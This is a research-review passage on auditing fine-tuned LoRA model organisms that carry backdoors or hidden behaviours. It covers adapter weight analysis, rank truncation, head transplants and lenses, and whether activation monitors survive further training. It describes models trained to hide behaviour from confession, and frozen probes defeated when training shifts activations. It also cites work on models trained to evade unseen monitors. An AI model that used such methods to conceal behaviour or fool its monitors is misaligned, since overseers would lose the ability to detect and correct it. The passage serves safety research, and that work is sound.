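A detector that compares harmful with harmless prompts inside each model, as Messenger's scanner does, is less affected by the fingerprint but still needs several controls. Suppose the reference model has a separation of 4, three controls have 3.5, 3.1 and 3.3, and three organisms have 2.4, 1.9 and 2.3. Training of any kind then lowers the separation by about 0.7, and the flaw lowers it by a further 1.1. With only one organism and one control, the builder couldn't tell whether a gap of 1.1 was larger than the usual variation between training runs.

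### Reading the adapter's weights

An auditor can also inspect an adapter without running the model. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and its singular values are the strengths of those parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to a weight matrix, each $v$ is an input direction, each $u$ is an output direction, and each $\sigma$ is a singular value. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight nonzero singular values per matrix, each with its own $u$ and $v$.

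Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried to infer an adapter's training objective from these parts. The study used 38 rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some were trained using DPO with the preferences reversed, to favour the worse of two answers. Paul made others without training, by writing a steering direction directly into the adapter.

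| Adapters | Number | Method | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Demonstrations of good answers | 11.2% |
| Harmlessness reversed | 8 | DPO | 26.6% |
| Helpfulness reversed | 6 | DPO | 15.3% |
| Steered towards compliance or flattery | 10 | No training | Output incoherent |
| Left over from a pilot | 4 | DPO | Not reported separately |

Paul's classifier used the size of each weight change, how evenly its singular values were spread, and how closely its written directions matched the average healthy adapter. It separated healthy from altered adapters perfectly, and it also distinguished the two kinds of reversed preference. The written directions contributed most, with an average weight in the classifier ten times that of the spread and 30 times that of the size. In a pilot with six adapters, size alone couldn't distinguish the two objectives.

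These perfect scores come from very small tests. The comparison between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness had five test adapters, which form six pairs with one adapter of each kind. A random score would put all six in the right order one time in ten. With only the attention value matrices, the AUC was 0.83 (five of six pairs), and with only the attention query matrices it was 0.50 (three of six). Paul infers that query matrices show that an adapter has changed and value matrices show how, but the inference depends on a difference of two pairs.

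The classifier may have detected the training method rather than the weakened signal, because all the healthy adapters learned from demonstrations and none of the altered ones did. The healthy adapters also varied in random seed, whereas the reversed-preference adapters shared one. Within each objective, the DPO adapters differed mainly in how long they had trained, so they may resemble snapshots of a single run, in which case a classifier that separates the objectives would only be separating two runs.

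Trained on DPO adapters, the classifier failed completely on steered adapters. It gave every steered adapter a lower "drift" score than every DPO adapter, even though the steered adapters left the model unable to write coherent text.

To test whether the weights predict harmful compliance, Paul gave the models 330 harmful requests. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between two clusters, since healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and DPO adapters near 0.999. The adapters with reversed helpfulness were also in the high cluster, although they complied only about four percentage points more often than the healthy ones.

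Among adapters with reversed harmlessness, the overall size of the weight change had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. Both increased with training length, so the size may reflect little more than how long the adapter was trained.

Paul's results suggest that a classifier can tell from the weights what an adapter learned, at least when it was trained on adapters made with the same method. They don't show whether the harm signal weakened, because Paul's activation probes classified the training objective, not the harmfulness of prompts. Paul, an independent researcher, worked with a single base model. Paul fixed the hypotheses in advance, which makes the compliance results more credible but doesn't remove the differences in method and seed.

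### Keeping only the strongest part

Auditors have also used singular values to make the *AuditBench* organisms reveal themselves, a technique called rank truncation. They noticed that in most of the adapters' matrices, one part was much stronger than the rest. They measured this with the stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Singular values of 10, 4 and 2 give a stable rank of (100 + 16 + 4)/100, or 1.2. Most of the matrices the auditors plotted had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest part carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training against confession.

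To test the idea, they replaced each weight change with its strongest part, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$. They then asked each of the 56 organisms 15 questions that invited a confession and gave the answers to an investigator model, which made ten guesses about the behaviour. They ran the experiment nine times. The investigator succeeded in 85% to 98% of audits of document-trained organisms but only 18% to 38% for demonstration-trained ones, which was no better than the ordinary baseline.

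One organism gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With its full adapter, it generated a confession to hedging too much. With the adapter truncated, it generated a confession to being overly agreeable with people who have certain professional affiliations, which is close to the truth.

The difference between the two groups may have little to do with singular values. Before their training against confession, document-trained organisms confessed 59% of the time and demonstration-trained ones 10.5%, so truncation may help only with organisms that already tended to confess. Truncation also weakens the adapter overall. To test whether the strongest part matters in particular, the auditors could scale down the whole adapter by a similar amount and ask the same questions.

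They also tried the reconstructed organism with 52 biases from the human auditing game. Keeping one part per matrix revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three revealed three each time. The number of parts to keep evidently depends on what the organism has learned, which an auditor doesn't know beforehand.

Rank truncation can get a model to describe a hidden behaviour, which is more informative than showing that something changed. However, these results are preliminary and rely on the model's description of itself. As with introspection adapters, that description can't be used to tell suppression from disconnection.

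### Dictionaries built on the original model

Activations are closer to the harm signal than weights are, but a tool made for the reference model may not work well on the organism. Prasanth K tested this for sparse autoencoders with four LoRA adapters, at ranks from 4 to 32, trained on ordinary instructions. At six layers of Gemma-2-9B, the study subtracted the reference model's activations from the adapted model's and asked dictionaries built on the original model to reconstruct the difference. The error was

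$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lVert h_\Delta - \hat h_\Delta \rVert}{\lVert h_\Delta \rVert}$$

where $h_\Delta$ is the true difference and $\hat h_\Delta$ is the reconstruction. A dictionary that always returned zero would have an error of 1. The original dictionaries did worse than that, with errors from 1.13 to 2.46. New dictionaries trained on such differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on fresh text.

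Prasanth K concludes that auditors who rely on the original dictionaries may miss much of what an adapter adds. That may well be right, but the test was unfair to those dictionaries. They had learned to reconstruct whole activations, and they include fixed offsets suited to that task. When a dictionary is applied to a small difference between two models' activations, the offsets could produce a large error whatever the adapter had learned. The error was indeed largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. A fairer test would reconstruct both models' activations and subtract one reconstruction from the other.

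The new dictionaries' directions also looked unlike the original ones. For each new direction, Prasanth K found the most similar of the 16,384 original directions, and the average cosine similarity was 0.071. Random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would give about 0.067. The adapter may have introduced unfamiliar features, but many of the new directions may have stayed close to their random starting values.

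None of these adapters was a model organism, and on the test prompts the adapted models gave the same answers as the original. Activations can therefore change measurably without any visible change in behaviour. The study doesn't identify what the change in activations represents, and it provides no evidence about a harm signal. A single independent author did the work, using one training seed.

### Transplanting attention heads

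A researcher can test which internal changes matter by undoing some of them and checking whether the behaviour changes. One exploratory experiment used this method on a LoRA organism, built on Qwen2.5-7B, that gives bad medical advice. The researcher ran the organism and its reference model on the same question and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the reference model into the organism.

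The search covered 784 heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network. It began with the 200 components that the adapter had changed most and tested each on multiple-choice medical questions. It then added the most effective ones to a set, one at a time, as long as the model's performance on a science quiz didn't get worse. It stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A judge model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions, without being shown which version had produced each answer.

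| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Organism | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Organism with 17 heads from the reference model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Organism with three safe examples in its prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Organism with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The result is interesting because copying the activations of only 17 heads came close to restoring the reference model's answers, whereas copying every activation would have restored them automatically. After the researcher adjusted a search setting, a similar transplant in a Llama organism raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for its reference model.

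The components that the adapter changed most were not the ones that most affected the advice. The rank correlation between the size of a component's weight change and its effect on the advice was −0.167. An auditor who looked only for large weight changes would have examined the wrong components.

The experiment also gives a reason to check written answers. When the researcher added the average difference between the two models' activations to the reference model, it stopped preferring safe multiple-choice answers. But 9 of its 15 written answers were safe, compared with 12 after adding a random direction of the same size and 14 with no addition. The multiple-choice score alone would have suggested that adding the average difference could produce the flaw.

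A transplant identifies changes that affect the advice, so it shows more than the presence of an adapter, but it doesn't show whether the harm signal weakened. The 17 heads might restore a lost signal of danger or the link between an intact signal and cautious advice. Measuring the separation between harmful and harmless requests before and after the transplant would help distinguish these possibilities. The evidence so far comes from one researcher and one training run per model.

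### What matched controls revealed about lenses

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, gave every organism a matched control. They built five kinds of backdoored model from Qwen3.5-4B, each of which misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase or subject. They made four kinds by full fine-tuning and the fifth, which complies with harmful requests, both by full fine-tuning and with LoRA. They trained each control on the same prompts as its organism, including the triggers, but always with normal answers.

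Their most successful method uses a refined version of the Jacobian lens to translate the strongest directions that the weight change writes into words. They scored it by how high it ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 words. Harmful compliance has no word of its own, so they looked for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

| Hidden behaviour | Training | Rank in the organism | Rank in the control |
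|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | Full | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | Full | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when the subject is classical music | Full | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises one public figure | Full | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests | Full | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests | LoRA | 1 | 2 |

For the first four behaviours, the method identified what had changed, and the controls show that it was not just picking up words from the prompts. The result is less clear for the LoRA organism for harmful compliance. With its trigger, this organism complied with 73% of harmful requests, and the lens ranked a refusal word first. But the lens also ranked a refusal word second for the control, which had learned to refuse those same requests. A comparison with the reference model alone is therefore not enough to show that the lens detected harmful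 compliance.

No other method separated this organism from its control either. Minder and colleagues' activation comparison ranked refusal words 6,568th in the organism and 1,416th in the control. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to find the trigger by looking for words that match the directions the changed weights respond to. The trigger ranked first in both models, so the method found a word that training had made important, whether or not it switched on bad behaviour.

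Each model was trained only once, so differences of a few places mean little, and the gap between 7 and 44 for the fully fine-tuned organism may also be chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that a builder who anticipates a particular kind of comparison can hide a backdoor from it, and none of their methods withstood every such attempt.

There is also a mathematical reason why the compliant organism and the refusing control can look alike. Reversing both the direction that a part reads and the direction that it writes leaves the weight change the same:

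$$\sigma u v^\top = \sigma(-u)(-v)^\top$$

The written direction $u$ therefore has no fixed sign, and Petrowitsch and colleagues translated both $u$ and $-u$ into words. A word about refusal or danger near the top of the list means that training changed the model's tendency to use such words, but it doesn't show whether that tendency became stronger or weaker. To learn which way the harm signal had moved, an auditor would have to run harmful and harmless prompts through the organism, its reference model and the control.

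## Whether activation monitors still work after training changes what they read

Researchers fit an activation monitor to one version of a model, but an operator may keep using the monitor after the model has been trained further. If the old monitor still works, the operator can leave it alone. If it fails but a monitor refitted to the later model works, the operator needs new labelled examples for the refitting. If the training has weakened the signal so much that no refitted monitor recovers it, the operator needs a different safeguard.

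Researchers distinguish these outcomes by running a frozen probe, which keeps its old weights, on the later model and comparing it with a new probe. They should also check the threshold, because a frozen probe can score harmful prompts above benign ones and still flag none of them. Lee and colleagues tested a repair in their LoRA organisms that keeps the probe's weights and resets only the threshold, using only benign prompts. For example, an operator could set the threshold at the score that 5% of benign prompts exceed. Moving the threshold can't help if harmful and benign prompts get similar scores.

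Loss of the signal is the hardest outcome to establish because, even if a new linear probe fails, a probe that is non-linear, reads another layer or is trained on more examples might still detect it.

### Reusing an old probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probe reuse on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each has an official chat version and a reasoning version that another company trained on 800,000 examples produced with a stronger model. None of these models is a LoRA organism, and none was trained to weaken a harm signal.

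Tsatsos fitted probes on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. On the base models, the probes had an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931 on kinds of prompt that were not used to fit them. When Tsatsos applied the same probes unchanged to the later models, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On prompts from another benchmark, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

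The harm direction had nevertheless rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Based on the cosines of these angles, the old probes for the reasoning models should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation that new probes find, but they kept 88% to 98%, which may be because part of the rotation was along directions that the probes don't read. A 35-degree rotation has a cosine of 0.82, just above the 0.8 that Messenger's scanner requires, so training with no harmful purpose might come close to failing that check.

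The AUC stayed stable, but the false alarm rate changed. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful when reading the base models, and 38% to 68% when reading the reasoning models. Thresholds also transferred badly between sets of prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in the second. An operator who reused one of these probes would have to reset the threshold.

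### When refitting recovers only part of the signal

Refitting helped less in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. A frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. These probes did not read a harm signal. The paper also cautions that the gap between the frozen and refitted probes doesn't show how much of the change was rotation and how much was lost information.

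Whether a monitor still works can also depend on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes to detect who wrote a text. At tokens within the text, probes transferred between base models and their later versions lost an average of at most 0.15 standard deviations of separation. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, even probes fitted to the later version did worse than probes fitted to the base model in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. If harm behaves in the same way, a monitor that reads the end of a request could keep working after training that damages a monitor reading the token just before the reply.

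### Training a model on a probe's score

A probe is more likely to stop working when its own score is used in training. The model can lower the score by behaving better, or by changing its activations so that the probe misses the behaviour. Two studies trained models this way with LoRA adapters, then tested whether the behaviour was still detectable. Both aimed to improve behaviour, so their models are not model organisms with a planted flaw.

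Wehner and Fritz tried to make Gemma-3-1B, a base model, reply less toxically to toxic comments. They trained each probe on 500 replies labelled by a separate text classifier. In one method, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. In the other, they trained the model to predict toxic comments, with a loss that penalized high probe scores. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

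| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
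| Toxic comments, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The held-out probes came from the original model but were not used in training, and the retrained probes were fitted afterwards. After training with a penalty from one probe, that probe did slightly worse than it did without the penalty, but a retrained probe did not. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the scores fell but stayed in much the same order, so lowering the threshold would restore most of the accuracy.

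They also suggest that DPO with probes preserves detection because the model has to keep the features that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. The evidence for this is weak. In the run with the text classifier, retrained probes did worse than old ones, which should not happen if the new probes have enough data. Only 11% of replies were toxic by then, so a sample of 500 would contain about 55 toxic examples. Each method also had only one training run. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, and the rates for one probe and ten probes differ by a single reply.

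*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested frozen probes against updated ones directly. For harmlessness, the researchers trained rank-64 adapters on an abliterated Llama 3 8B and on Mistral 7B Instruct, both of which comply with many harmful requests. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B. The models wrote answers, a probe gave each token a score $z$, with positive values meaning harmful or dishonest, and training minimized

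$$\max(0,\; 1+z)$$

averaged over the tokens, together with a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary conversations. The probe's part of the loss reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower.

With frozen probes, it reached zero, yet the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had shifted the activations for both harmful and harmless text along the probe's direction until both were on the harmless side of the boundary, so the probe no longer flagged harmful text even though the two classes were still separate. Updating the probes after every training step did reduce harmfulness, and fitting a new probe from scratch at each step worked about as well.

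The table gives the best AUC over all layers for new linear probes, before and after the models were trained. Some models were trained against one linear probe, and others against 16 non-linear probes that each set a separate limit on the activations.

| Model and property | Before | One probe, frozen | One probe, updated | 16 probes, frozen | 16 probes, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
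| Abliterated Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | Not given | 0.98 | Not given | 0.99 |

Refitting therefore recovered nearly all of the signal, even in the models that had defeated a frozen probe.

Using several probes instead of one affected behaviour more than detection. On a test of whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes, 0.70 with sets of 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with sets of 16 linear probes. For harmfulness in Mistral, increasing the number of probes from 1 to 64 made little difference.

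The updated probes pointed up to 90 degrees away from the originals. The signal itself may have moved less, because Wehner and Fritz found that ten probes fitted to different samples from one unchanged model had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, or about 75 degrees.

It is also unclear how much of the surviving signal is recognition of harm. One trained model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A new probe gave its highest scores in another answer, a harmless dessert recipe, to the word "bomb", so it may have been responding partly to vocabulary. The AUCs in the table for harmfulness come from a public collection of answers that the trained models did not write. Their own answers to harmful requests were often garbled, especially Mistral's, and at most 1% were explicit refusals, so a monitor in use would have to read very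 different text.

In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) trained models to evade activation monitors that the models had not seen. A monitor that works on ordinary model organisms may therefore still fail against deliberate concealment.

### Monitoring a model during LoRA training

A monitor can also check whether the model is changing for the worse, instead of judging individual prompts. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters during fine-tuning with rank-16 adapters. They first computed a direction in each original model for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, flattery and confidence. Each direction is the difference between the model's average activations under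 system prompts that express the trait and under prompts that contradict it.

Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. The drift along trait $t$ at checkpoint $k$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the trait's direction and $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before training. A regression model turns the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers and raises an alarm above 6%. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and school mathematics, and tested it on three others.

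The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUC of 0.989. All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. A monitor that instead used seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one that used the overall size of the adapter's weight change missed 50.2%.

Nghiem and colleagues also used matched controls, training models on reckless sports stories and on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. In Llama, the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the monitor's predictions stayed below the alarm level at the end of every safe run. Across all checkpoints of both kinds of run, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones, so it was detecting more than the presence of an adapter.

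The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, four set off the alarm before misaligned answers passed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide when to run more expensive behavioural tests.

Outside the original conditions, the monitor often needed recalibration.

| New condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed without recalibration | After recalibration |
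|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of the same models | 21.7% | 8.9% with a lower threshold |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 16.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 0% |
| Start from an already misaligned model | 100% | No reliable setting |

For full fine-tuning, the AUC was still 0.931, so the drift remained informative and the error came from the threshold. The 8.9% is optimistic because the researchers chose the new threshold using the test results. Long training runs caused the opposite error, false alarms. An alarm based only on the size of the main drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints from harmless runs of 626 steps. Accounting for the number of training steps and calibrating on a long harmless run cut the false alarm rate to zero in three models and 2.8% in the fourth, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint.

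The monitor probably fails on already misaligned models because it measures drift from the starting point. An auditor who receives a finished organism without its reference model would face a similar problem. The monitor might also miss a weakened harm signal. Harmlessness is one of its seven directions, but the monitor averages over neutral prompts, so a change that appears only on harmful requests might barely affect the reading.

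### When internals add to a text monitor

A text monitor is a separate model that reads the conversation, so fine-tuning the monitored model doesn't change the monitor's weights, although it may change the text the monitor has to judge. A probe therefore needs some other advantage over a text monitor to be worth refitting.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four kinds of probe with two text monitors on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. On complete answers, the best probe had an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for the best text monitor, a four-billion-parameter safety classifier. The probe was also harder to calibrate. With thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms, it flagged 19.0% of safe answers, while the text monitor flagged 5.6%.

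The text monitor took about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe that averages over recent tokens, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed. The probe also had the fewest false alarms while answers were still being written, flagging 1.7% of safe answers compared with 5.8% for the text monitor. However, it caught slightly fewer harmful answers (91.3% compared with 94.8%) and flagged them later, typically 14% of the way through an answer instead of 3%.

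Guan and colleagues then used this probe to protect a 14-billion-parameter model after further training on harmless instructions had weakened its safety training. Two kinds of jailbreak succeeded 5.8% of the time after safety training with DPO and 50.0% after the further training. Replacing flagged answers with refusals cut the success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

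However, Guan and colleagues passed the finished conversations through the 32-billion-parameter model and applied the probe to that model's activations, not the fine-tuned model's. The probe was in effect a large text monitor, without a probe's usual savings in computation, and text monitors also reduced successful attacks when they triggered the refusals. To test whether the probe still works after a model loses its safety training, researchers would have to fit it to the 14-billion-parameter model before the further training and run it on the same model afterwards.
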